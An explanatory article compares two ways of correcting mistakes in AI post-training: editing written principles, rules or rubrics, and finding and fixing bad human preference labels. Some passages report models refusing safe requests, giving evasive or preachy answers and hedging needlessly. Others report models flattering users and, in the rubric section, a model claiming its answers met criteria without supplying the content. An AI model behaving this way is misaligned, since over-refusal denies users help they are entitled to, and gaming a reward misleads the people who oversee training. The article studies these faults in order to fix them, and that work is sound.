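# Fixing mistakes in AI training: editing a written principle or correcting preference labels

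## How principles and preference labels shape a model, and where mistakes enter

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions, and it reproduces whatever was common in the writing, including abuse. A second phase, called post-training, turns it into an assistant with a particular style and limits on what it will do. Much of this phase depends on judgments about which of two possible answers is better. Developers can pay people to make those judgments one pair at a time, or they can write down principles, such as "choose the less harmful answer", and have another AI model apply them.

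Both methods can introduce mistakes that someone then has to fix. One view is that a mistake in a written principle is much easier to fix, because the developer can change the sentence and the correction applies everywhere, whereas a mistake in human judgments is spread across thousands or millions of records. A second view is that developers can find and fix bad judgments too. A third is that revising a document does not by itself change a model. All three views depend on how each method trains a model, which this section explains first.

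### From human choices to a score

Training on human judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of current post-training, alongside training on example answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. RLHF is mainly used for style and for preferences that people find hard to put into rules.

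Suppose a user writes that they slept badly last night and asks what to do. The developer wants practical advice, with a doctor mentioned only if there are signs of illness. The model writes two answers, one suggesting less coffee and the usual bedtime, and the other telling the user to see a doctor. A rater picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 training prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking gives between 6 and 36 pairs of answers to compare. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,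 2022). Their main dataset held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

The labels then train a second model, the reward model (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model). It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score r. Two scores translate into a predicted preference by this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater prefers answer A. A lead of 1 for answer A gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices the raters made.

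In the simplest case, 100 raters see the same two answers about sleep, and 80 choose the practical one. The reward model fits these labels best when the difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39, because the formula then gives exactly 80%. Some of those 80 raters, however, may have chosen wrongly.

| Labels for practical advice | Labels for "see a doctor" | Best-fitting score difference | Predicted preference for advice |
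|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 79 | 21 | 1.32 | 79% |
| 60 | 40 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 45 | 55 | −0.20 | 45% |

One bad label moves the difference by about 0.06. Among 1,000 labels in the same proportion, it would move the difference by about 0.006, too little to notice in the finished model. Thirty-five bad labels in the same direction reverse the sign, and training then rewards the needless referral. Real datasets have fewer labels per comparison than this example. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons, so a reward model has to combine evidence from similar prompts. A label about sleep therefore also slightly shifts the scores of answers about headaches and stress.

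In the last step, the assistant answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the assistant more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant drifts far from its starting version, because optimizing hard for an imperfect score tends to exploit its flaws. Bai and colleagues ran this step on 137,000 prompts from their dataset and 369,000 more written by a language model, with the reward model alone scoring the answers. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the labels.

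### From written principles to a score

In the same year, Anthropic published a method that replaces some of the raters with written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it complied with bad requests. They gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it named an app. They then used a prewritten instruction to have the model identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and another to have it rewrite the answer without those faults. In the new version, the model declined and explained that the break-in would invade the neighbor's privacy.

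Each such pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision, counted as a principle. The researchers wrote sixteen principles and drew one at random for each of the four rounds they ran on each of 182,831 prompts. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the revised answers, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The second stage produces preference labels. The newly trained model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A separate AI model, the grader, receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle drawn at random from another set of sixteen. One such principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities the grader gave to each answer as the label, so a close call might be recorded as 0.6 against 0.4. This worked much better than rounding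 every label to 0 or 1. As is standard, the labels then train a reward model, whose scores guide reinforcement learning.

The 2022 system's reward model learned harmlessness from 182,831 comparisons by the grader and helpfulness from 135,296 comparisons by people, so human labels still made up more than two fifths of its data. The first model used the principles to revise its answers, and the grader used them to choose between answers. The final assistant then learned from the revisions and the reward model's scores. Rewording a principle therefore affects the assistant only after someone runs the later training steps again.

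Those sixteen principles were chosen ad hoc for research. The documents that now serve this purpose are long and public. Claude's constitution describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends for the model and gives reasons for them, whereas an earlier version listed standalone principles. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave and has Claude use it to generate training data, including sample conversations, answers that follow the document and rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics and default behavior on matters such as honesty and style (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

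Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Model Spec is mainly for people, including staff, users and policymakers, and calls it "an interface, not an implementation". The Model Spec describes the behavior the company wants and leaves open how training produces it. Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

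### The instructions behind the labels

Human raters also follow written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model follows their own preferences as well as the raters', because "we write the labeling instructions". They also answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Their instructions for the final evaluations define helpful, truthful and harmless answers, with examples of each. When these qualities conflict, raters should put truth and harmlessness first, unless one answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not on a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

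The researchers had given raters a different rule for the labels that trained the model, telling them to put helpfulness to the user first. They also changed the instructions during the project when wording proved confusing or inconsistent. As a result, labels from different stages reflect somewhat different criteria.

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers much shorter instructions than OpenAI gave its raters. Bai and colleagues asked the crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest reply, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke the model, and otherwise let them decide what those words meant. Researchers and crowdworkers later agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, while OpenAI's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The tasks and the people differed, so the gap is weak evidence that longer instructions help. Some recent projects give raters very detailed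 instructions. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human judgments, had to score each answer on five scales, rank the answers and justify the ranking in writing.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that many published instructions don't specify whose standards raters should apply. A rater told to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless may not know whether to apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards. Different raters then choose different standards, and the dataset mixes the resulting labels. Coyne argues that constitutional principles are usually specific enough to carry some of the designers' own preferences.

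Principles and preference labels differ partly in where developers use text. Both methods start from written guidance, and in their classic versions both turn it into preference labels and then into a reward model. An AI grader applies the guidance in the first method, and people apply it in the second. If the wording changes, the grader only needs more computation to relabel the whole dataset, while people would have to make their judgments again. Labeling instructions are easy to overlook because developers often release neither them nor the labels. A mistake that looks like a flaw in thousands of human choices may come from one sentence in those instructions.

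### Where a mistake can enter

If the finished assistant tells every user who slept badly to see a doctor, the fault can lie at any of three points.

A specification error is a mistake in the written principle or labeling instruction, such as a rule to prefer answers that recommend a doctor whenever health comes up. The more faithfully raters and graders follow the rule, the more consistently the error appears in their judgments.

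In an application error, the text is right but someone applies it wrongly. For example, the instruction says to suggest a doctor only when there are signs of illness, but a tired rater prefers the response with a referral because it sounds responsible, or a grader mistakes one bad night for a symptom. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue, expertise, culture and the design of the labeling interface as influences on human judgments. Such errors do little harm when they cancel out, but they don't always. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

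A generalization error occurs when the written principle and the labels are both right, but the model learns something unintended from them. For example, if nearly every health question in the training data described chest pain or a high fever, sending the user to a doctor would be correct each time, but the model might learn to do it for all health questions. OpenAI lists this among the reasons its models depart from the Model Spec, explaining that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation.

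Real failures are seldom this easy to classify. InstructGPT, for example, hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that no one could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction to reward "epistemic humility" had led raters to favor answers that hedge. The mistake could lie in the instruction or in raters applying it too strongly. The model also accepted the false premise of a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers suspected that it had generalized incorrectly because few training prompts contained false premises.

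Anthropic ran into a problem similar to the sleep example. Early models in Bai and colleagues' project recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to training that had pushed too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. They thought the instructions had contributed, because raters in the harmlessness task picked the more harmful reply, so the model learned what to avoid but little about what a good reply to a difficult message looks like. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, without having to rewrite an instruction or correct a label.

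Who may decide that a label is wrong depends on whom the raters represent. Coyne points out that developers may overrule any label they disagree with if the raters stand in for them. But if the raters represent the public and have some authority of their own, the same correction overrides the people whose judgment the developers set out to collect. People who talk of fixing labels, or of raters misapplying an instruction, mostly assume that the raters stand in for the developers.

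Whatever a developer decides to change, the repair can be judged on three points. The first is whether someone can trace the error, such as a needless referral to a doctor, to a sentence in the principles, a batch of labels or a gap in the prompts. The second is whether training on the corrected text or data changes what the assistant does. The third is whether the fix leaves other behavior intact, so that an assistant that stops sending tired people to the doctor still sends people with chest pain.

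## The case for editing the written principle

If a written principle makes an assistant tell every tired user to see a doctor, someone can add "only when there are signs of illness" and have the grader judge the answers again. A set of human labels contains no written rule to edit in this way. Anthropic made this argument when it first published its method of training with written principles.

Bai and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, which developers often keep private. Publishing the labels would explain little, because "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information". The sixteen principles used to generate the paper's AI labels fit on about a page. Bai and colleagues also argued that developers cannot avoid choosing principles. A team that trains on labels alone still chooses principles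 but leaves them implicit in the data.

One of the four reasons Bai and colleagues gave for developing their method was to save time, because a team could change the training objective without collecting new human labels. They expected this to make experiments much easier, so that researchers could generate labels for dozens of behaviors and study how those behaviors interact. Anthropic's 2023 summary of the work adds that crowdworkers no longer have to read as many offensive answers.

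Putting the objective in a few sentences also makes each sentence matter more. For this reason, Bai and colleagues advised studying the principles carefully, and they thought a larger group of stakeholders should eventually refine them.

### Labels that went on rewarding refusals

Anthropic's main example of a mistake in human labels came from its own earlier assistant, which had learned helpfulness and harmlessness from crowdworkers. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the assistant said it could not respond. It gave a similar canned reply to a question about why so many prisoners are Black or Brown. After one objectionable question, it could go on refusing for the rest of the conversation.

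Bai and colleagues traced the empty refusals to the labels. They had asked workers only to choose the more harmless answer, and "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful. This was a specification error, since workers who followed the instruction faithfully would reward such refusals.

A footnote gives a second possible cause, the earlier practice of having workers pick the more harmful reply. In the paper on human feedback, Bai and colleagues explained that a flat refusal was easy to learn and probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. They wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, a skill they nicknamed "hostage negotiation". They planned to teach it with new data in which workers chose the best reply. Early attempts had gone badly because workers found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful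 one, and often made errors.

By the time of *Constitutional AI*, the team had changed its instructions to tell workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained any objection. But this applied only to the workers who compared finished models. The labels used to train the human-feedback reward model had already been collected and did not change, so that model probably went on rewarding evasive answers while workers following the new instructions marked them down. The assistant's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of reinforcement learning, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this was because it was becoming increasingly evasive.

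The assistant trained on written principles was almost never evasive. It answered the question about prisons by discussing racial bias in policing and sentencing. This result supports the method, but it is weaker evidence of how much work it takes to fix each kind of mistake. The assistant had also learned from rewritten answers in its first training stage, and the paper includes no model trained on human labels collected under the corrected instruction, which might also have stopped refusing.

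### Rewriting principles to make the assistant less preachy

The new method caused its own problems when Bai and colleagues trained the assistant for too long. The assistant became harsh toward users or told them in most answers that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". In one example from the paper, a user asks whether Asians can be trusted. The assistant calls the stereotypes behind the question incredibly offensive, urges the user to study the harms of racism and suggests therapy.

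This time the team could edit the text, so they rewrote principles to discourage accusatory answers and overreactions. Three of the sixteen published principles for the grader contain such wording. Under one of them, the grader should choose the less harmful answer but avoid any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

Bai and colleagues reported only that this "seemed to improve behavior qualitatively". They reported no measurements of the assistant before and after the edit, and they described two other changes that also seemed to help, using sixteen principles instead of one for every label and making the labels less extreme. When the grader reasoned in writing before choosing, it usually gave its choice a probability close to 100%, so the team limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the formula for preference labels, a 99% preference corresponds to a score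 difference of about 4.6, and a 60% preference to only 0.4. Limiting the labels therefore weakens the reward for an extreme answer even if every principle stays the same. The paper doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new wording.

Editing a single principle also has a limited effect, because each comparison used only one of the sixteen. Each principle was used for about 11,400 of the 182,831 harmlessness labels, so rewriting one leaves the rest unchanged. To correct a fault everywhere, the developer would have to edit every principle that encourages it or add the correction to all sixteen.

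If an assistant makes a specific mistake, such as apologizing too often, a developer who has written only a very general principle may have no relevant sentence to edit. In Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, researchers trained models on a principle that amounted to doing what is best for humanity. The largest models generalized from it well enough to become harmless assistants, but more detailed constitutions gave finer control over particular harms.

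### OpenAI's rules for refusals

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI built a much more detailed system, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wanted to avoid labeling mistakes. For example, some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favored those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The researchers wrote that fixing such a preference often means relabeling old data or collecting more. They also thought principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" left the grader too much discretion.

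OpenAI researchers broke the company's policy into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, judges the user, or provides resources like web links. A grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Separate rules then rank combinations of propositions for each kind of request. When a user asks for help with a crime, the ideal answer briefly apologizes, declines and adds nothing else. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with the forbidden content ranks lowest.

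For a user who mentions suicide, the ideal answer acknowledges the person's feelings, gently encourages them to seek help and does not list resources. The rule against listing resources, which replaces the annotators' preference for a US hotline, is one entry in a table that a developer can change. But it marks down any resource, including a phone number that would work for the user.

The system adds the grader's findings to the score from an ordinary reward model, which has learned only helpfulness from human labels:

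R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a number derived from the grader's judgments, such as the probability that the answer contains an apology, and each w is its weight. Requests that call for a firm refusal have 20 φ values, 15 for propositions and 5 for broader classes such as "ideal" and "disallowed".

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. A fitting program then looked for weights that would make the better answer in each pair win by at least one point. It did so by minimizing the average of this penalty:

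max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

People labeled only 518 answers by hand, and the team used these to refine the grader's prompts. The grader's findings go directly into the reward during reinforcement learning, so no second model has to learn the rules from labels, as one does in *Constitutional AI*.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of their largest assistant. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which version wrote them. F1 averages the two percentages and falls sharply when either is low.

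| Training signal | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The assistant with written rules came out ahead because it refused fewer harmless requests. The assistant trained on human safety labels had even refused to discuss how to steal a base in baseball. But the assistant trained on human labels was also safer. On a larger set of unsafe prompts from real conversations, it avoided disallowed content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the assistant with written rules. A developer worried mainly about dangerous answers could reasonably prefer the human labels.

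Those labels had already needed one repair. The first assistant trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. The instructions had asked annotators to collect varied answers without saying how often to include a bad refusal, so refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. Safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, yet the imbalance was enough to cause the failure, which the team noticed only after reinforcement learning had finished. The team then replaced one weaker answer to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. This needed no new human ratings, so a labeling mistake that follows a clear pattern can sometimes have a simple bulk fix.

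The experiments also suggest that written rules can offset faults in the labels without anyone having to find the labels responsible. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels reduced needless refusals by 16 percentage points in a medium-sized assistant. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data reduced needless refusals by about 10 points and also improved safety.

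### The work behind one changed rule

The ranking rules require an apology in every firm refusal. Suppose OpenAI decided that refusals should no longer include one. Mu and colleagues did not test this change, but their procedure shows what it would involve.

| Part of the system | What the new rule requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and ranking rules | Change the apology from required to undesired | A few words |
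| Grader prompts | Correct any description of the old policy and retest | Staff time |
| 518 hand-labeled answers | Nothing, because the labels record only whether an apology is present | None |
| Model-written answers | Write new ideal refusals for about 2,500 prompts and rank the others again | Computation |
| Weights | Fit them again and check the ranking on unused examples | Minutes on a laptop for the fitting |
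| Training on example answers | Repeat it with the new refusals | A training run |
| Reinforcement learning | Repeat it with the new reward | A training run |
| Evaluation | Redefine good refusal style, then test safety, needless refusals and general ability | Computation and human review |

The hand labels remain valid under the new rule because they record facts about an answer, such as whether it contains an apology, separately from what OpenAI prefers. In the comparison system, annotators combined the two in a single score from 1 to 7, with 7 for a refusal that had a short apology. About 2,700 training prompts called for a firm refusal, with four answers each, so the new rule would put some 10,700 ratings in doubt. A program could find most apologies by searching for "sorry" and then adjust the scores, but it would have more trouble if the changed rule concerned judgmental language.

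OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* said that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, and that developers could update the rules quickly "without the need for extensive retraining". The reward can be updated quickly because its weights take minutes to fit, but the assistant itself must be trained again before its behavior changes, since this method does not have it read the rules when it answers. Mu and colleagues claim only that correcting a rule is generally much faster than collecting human data again. They note that a more accurate grader prompt applies immediately to all the data, whereas a new instruction to annotators may mean discarding old labels.

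A hypothetical example with one feature, whether the response apologizes, illustrates what refitting the weights does. The reward model scores two refusals of a request for malicious software, giving the apologetic one 1.2 and the plain one 0.8. The grader estimates the probability of an apology as 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

Under the old rule, the apologetic refusal should win by at least one point. It already leads by 0.4, and a weight of about 0.67 on the apology raises that lead to one point. Under the new rule, the plain refusal should win by one point, so the weight must also cancel the 0.4 lead and changes to about −1.56. The apologetic refusal then scores −0.28 and the plain one 0.72.

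This only works if the grader can detect an apology. If it gave the two refusals probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same correction would need a weight of −7, and small grader errors would change the reward a lot. If it gave both 0.5, no weight would produce the correction.

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on answers they had labeled by hand. Average accuracy rose with size, from 44% to 68%, 75% and 94%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. On apologies, accuracy rose from 38% for the smallest grader to 91% for the largest. A larger grader was not always more accurate, however. The second-largest was right only 29% of the time about whether an answer said the model couldn't comply, compared with 94% for the next smaller one. The researchers had tuned the grader's prompts on this set, so accuracy on new answers could be lower.

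A poor grader often misapplies a correct rule. For safe requests, the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons with the smallest grader and 1.5% with the largest. Assistants trained with larger graders also refused fewer safe requests. The researchers found that graders were better at answering a single specific question than at rating an answer against a whole policy, which is a practical reason to write separate propositions. They acknowledged that the method suits refusals better than tasks such as judging an essay, where good rules are harder to write.

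### Rubrics and the growing number of lines

Since 2025, researchers have extended written rewards well beyond refusals. Many now give each training prompt its own rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat *Constitutional AI* as pioneering work in this area. They describe a constitution as a general set of criteria and a rubric as the version for a particular prompt. Much as Anthropic originally did, they argue that people can read a list of criteria and control what it rewards, whereas a reward model gives a single score without an explanation.

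In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of many medical and scientific questions. It labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The simplest rubric reward, used in *RubricArmor* (2026), is the fraction of criteria an answer meets. One bad criterion in a rubric of ten can therefore shift the reward by 0.1.

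Editing a faulty criterion in one prompt's rubric corrects the reward for every answer to that prompt, but not for other prompts. With 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, 10,000 prompts have 70,000 to 200,000 criteria. If the model that writes the rubrics keeps making the same mistake, the mistake will be spread across them, much as a rater's bias is spread across labels. The developer can still look for a single sentence to change in the instructions for writing rubrics, but the model will then have to write the rubrics again.

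An instruction that the grader applies to every answer can have a much wider effect than correcting a single label. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that one model had learned to claim that its answers met the rubric without providing the required content. A search for such language flagged 75.2% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for a model prepared differently. The researchers then told the same grader not to give credit for these claims alone and had it judge the flagged answers again. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

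This is a direct measurement of how one added instruction can change a reward, and the instruction affected almost only the model with the fault. But the first model had already spent 600 steps of reinforcement learning under the old instruction, and lowering the score of its existing answers does not undo what it learned. *CARE* (2026) therefore proposes updating rubrics during training, as models discover ways to exploit them. The usual counterpart in RLHF is to collect new human feedback at intervals, which is slower and more expensive.

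Graders remain a weak point even with newer models. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared five candidate graders with a panel of three stronger models. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 62% to 93%. They then trained some assistants with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and others with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and checked the criteria that each grader newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

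In about a third of these errors, the criterion had two requirements and the grader accepted an answer that met only one. An editor might prevent some of them by splitting the criterion in two, which is how Mu and colleagues wrote their propositions.

Better wording helps with some of a developer's goals more than others. In an experiment with rubrics written by experts, *Autorubric* (2026) reports that the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 validation prompts. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

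Mahmoud and colleagues found that training with a rubric can make answers worse even when the graders are strong. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained assistant, but equally strong judges without it preferred the model from before training. The assistant had become better at including the items in the rubric, while its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics had left out important kinds of failure, and a stronger grader could not make up for that. A developer can find and correct a bad criterion by reading the rubric, but has to study the assistant's answers to discover that one is missing.

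## The case for correcting the labels

A rater who compares two whole answers can react to an odd tone or a misleading emphasis that no rubric mentions. Preference labels can therefore capture judgments that nobody has managed to write down. People who favor repairing labels add that random mistakes partly cancel out, and that software can detect many of the other mistakes.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that written criteria miss part of what raters want. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, relabel the public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic's early work on human feedback, using three short criteria for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model trained on these AI labels agreed with the reference labels on 75.0% of comparisons. Five more rounds of training on the AI labels it fit best raised agreement only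 to 75.7%. When people also labeled a selected batch in each round, about 5% of the full dataset in total, agreement reached 87.7%. The researchers did not tune the criteria carefully, so better wording might have closed some of the gap. But in content moderation, too, classifiers trained on labels can outperform models that are given the written policy.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, and one answer in each is clearly better. The better answer is longer in half of the comparisons and shorter in the other half. Raters get 200 labels wrong. If the mistakes are random, about 100 fall in each half. If raters tend to favor long answers, perhaps 50 fall where the better answer is longer and 150 where it is shorter.

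A simple reward model can fit these labels with two numbers, one for being the better answer and one for being the longer. The formula for preference labels gives the best-fitting values.

| | Random errors | Errors that favor length |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 200 | 200 |
| Better answer wins when it is longer | 80% | 90% |
| Better answer wins when it is shorter | 80% | 70% |
| Reward for quality | 1.39 | 1.52 |
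| Reward for length | 0 | 0.67 |

Both datasets have the same error rate, but only the one from raters who favor length teaches the model to reward length. Given two equally good answers, that model predicts a 66% chance that the longer one is preferred, and reinforcement learning would then train the assistant to write longer answers.

Collecting more labels helps only against random errors. With 1,000 labels, chance typically moves the reward for length about 0.08 away from zero, and with 100,000 labels only about 0.008. If raters favor length, the reward for it stays near 0.67 no matter how many labels they produce.

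Random errors weaken the reward, even though the better answer still scores higher. In the earlier example about sleep, reversing 22% of the labels at random lowers the preference for practical advice from 80% to 67% and halves the score difference to 0.69. A test that only counts which answer scores higher would show no change.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found much the same in real reward models. Wu trained two of them on Anthropic's 160,800 public comparisons after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers halved in the smaller model when 16.3% of the labels were reversed, and in the larger model when 32.6% were. These percentages exclude any errors already in the original labels. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with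 30% reversed.

So a reward model can tolerate many random labeling errors, but the usual accuracy test would hardly reveal them. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model already ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers. A model trained with half the labels reversed chose no better than chance, as judged by the model trained on the original labels, but its own scores for the chosen answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

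It also mattered which comparisons were mislabeled. Reversing the 30% with the closest scores nearly wiped out the signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest preferences left it largely intact. When 30% of labels were wrong at random, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. A reward model may rely more on simple features such as length as the signal about quality weakens, an effect the two-number example does not capture.

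Mistakes can stay hidden for a long time in widely used data. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated ratings. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but the bug was found only months after release, when someone inspected the data by hand. Reading every label is impractical, so developers need a way to decide which ones to read first.

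### Tracing a fault to particular labels

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The idea comes from statistics, where it helps to find outliers. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to reward models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the reward model on all the labels.
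2. Collect a small set of comparisons with trusted labels that expose the fault, such as cases where practical advice should beat a needless referral. Measure the model's loss on them, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the trusted choice. A higher loss means a worse model.
3. For each training label, calculate the gradient of its loss. The gradient shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would affect the fit to that label.
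4. Estimate how the parameters would move if the label counted slightly more. The other labels resist this movement, and a matrix called the Hessian, H, records how strongly.
5. Calculate whether the movement would raise or lower the loss on the trusted comparisons.

The last three steps combine into one formula:

influence of a label = −(gradient of trusted loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's loss)

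A positive value means giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons. Reviewers read the labels with the highest values first.

For example, a reward model might have a single parameter, a bonus for recommending a doctor. If 60 of 100 labels about one bad night's sleep favor the referral, the best-fitting bonus is ln(60/40), or 0.41. The trusted label favors practical advice, to which the model gives a probability of 40%, so the loss on that label is −ln(0.4), or 0.916. The gradient of the loss is 0.6 for each label that favors advice, including the trusted one, and −0.4 for each label that favors the referral. H is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

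Label for the referral: −0.6 × (1/0.24) × (−0.4) = +1.0

Label for practical advice: −0.6 × (1/0.24) × 0.6 = −1.5

The labels for the referral are therefore suspect. Dividing by the number of labels gives a prediction that removing one suspect label would lower the trusted loss by about 0.010. Refitting the model to the other 99 labels gives a trusted loss of 0.906, which confirms the prediction.

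Min and colleagues adjusted 42 million parameters, so the exact matrix would have had 42 million rows and columns. They used an approximation that replaces the matrix calculation with simpler products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. A developer could reuse the stored gradients to investigate another fault.

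To test the method, the researchers planted errors in a set of 15,000 of Anthropic's labels. In one experiment they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favor longer answers. In another they reversed 4.2% to favor sycophantic answers, which flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. Given one planted length error and one other label, the influence score ranked the error as more suspicious 80% of the time, compared with 71% for sycophancy errors. Guessing would give 50%.

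Those rates are good enough to produce a useful list of labels to check, but not to clean a whole dataset. By the paper's figures, catching 80% of the planted length errors would require flagging about 5,500 of the 15,000 labels, of which only some 790 were planted errors. Catching 80% of the planted sycophancy errors would require flagging more than half of the dataset. Some of the other flagged labels were probably wrong to begin with, so the true share of errors among all flagged labels would be somewhat higher.

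The method also requires developers to know what fault they are looking for. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to target the suspected fault and resemble the training data. Trusted comparisons from another dataset reduced the success rate for length errors from 80% to 62%. When the researchers used comparisons in which the better answer was long, the ranking was worse than guessing. For example, a developer must notice that the assistant flatters people, as OpenAI's users did with GPT-4o in 2025, before using influence scores to find the labels responsible.

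### An audit of Anthropic's public labels

Min and colleagues next applied the method to Anthropic's original labels, without planting any errors. For each fault, they took the 100 most suspicious comparisons and 100 random ones. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, chose the more helpful and honest answer without seeing the original label, and could declare a tie. The table counts a label as wrong when they preferred the answer it had ranked lower.

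| Suspected fault | Wrong among top 100 | Wrong among 100 random | Labels read per error, ranked | Labels read per error, random | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoring length | 47 | 13 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 72% |
| Favoring sycophancy | 55 | 33 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 40% |

To find 55 wrong labels in the sycophancy data, a reviewer would have to read about 167 comparisons chosen at random, but only 100 using the ranking. For length, the ranking reduces the number to read from about 362 to 100. In one of these comparisons, a user asked whom to call when locked out of a car. The original rater preferred an answer about using an app to get a jump-start over one that suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number.

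These savings apply only to the top of the list, which is a small part of the dataset. If a third of all 15,000 labels in the sycophancy data are wrong, the audit found about 1% of the errors. The high error rate in the random sample also suggests that people often disagree about which answer is better, so a reviewer's different choice does not prove that the original rater made a mistake, let alone that sycophancy caused it.

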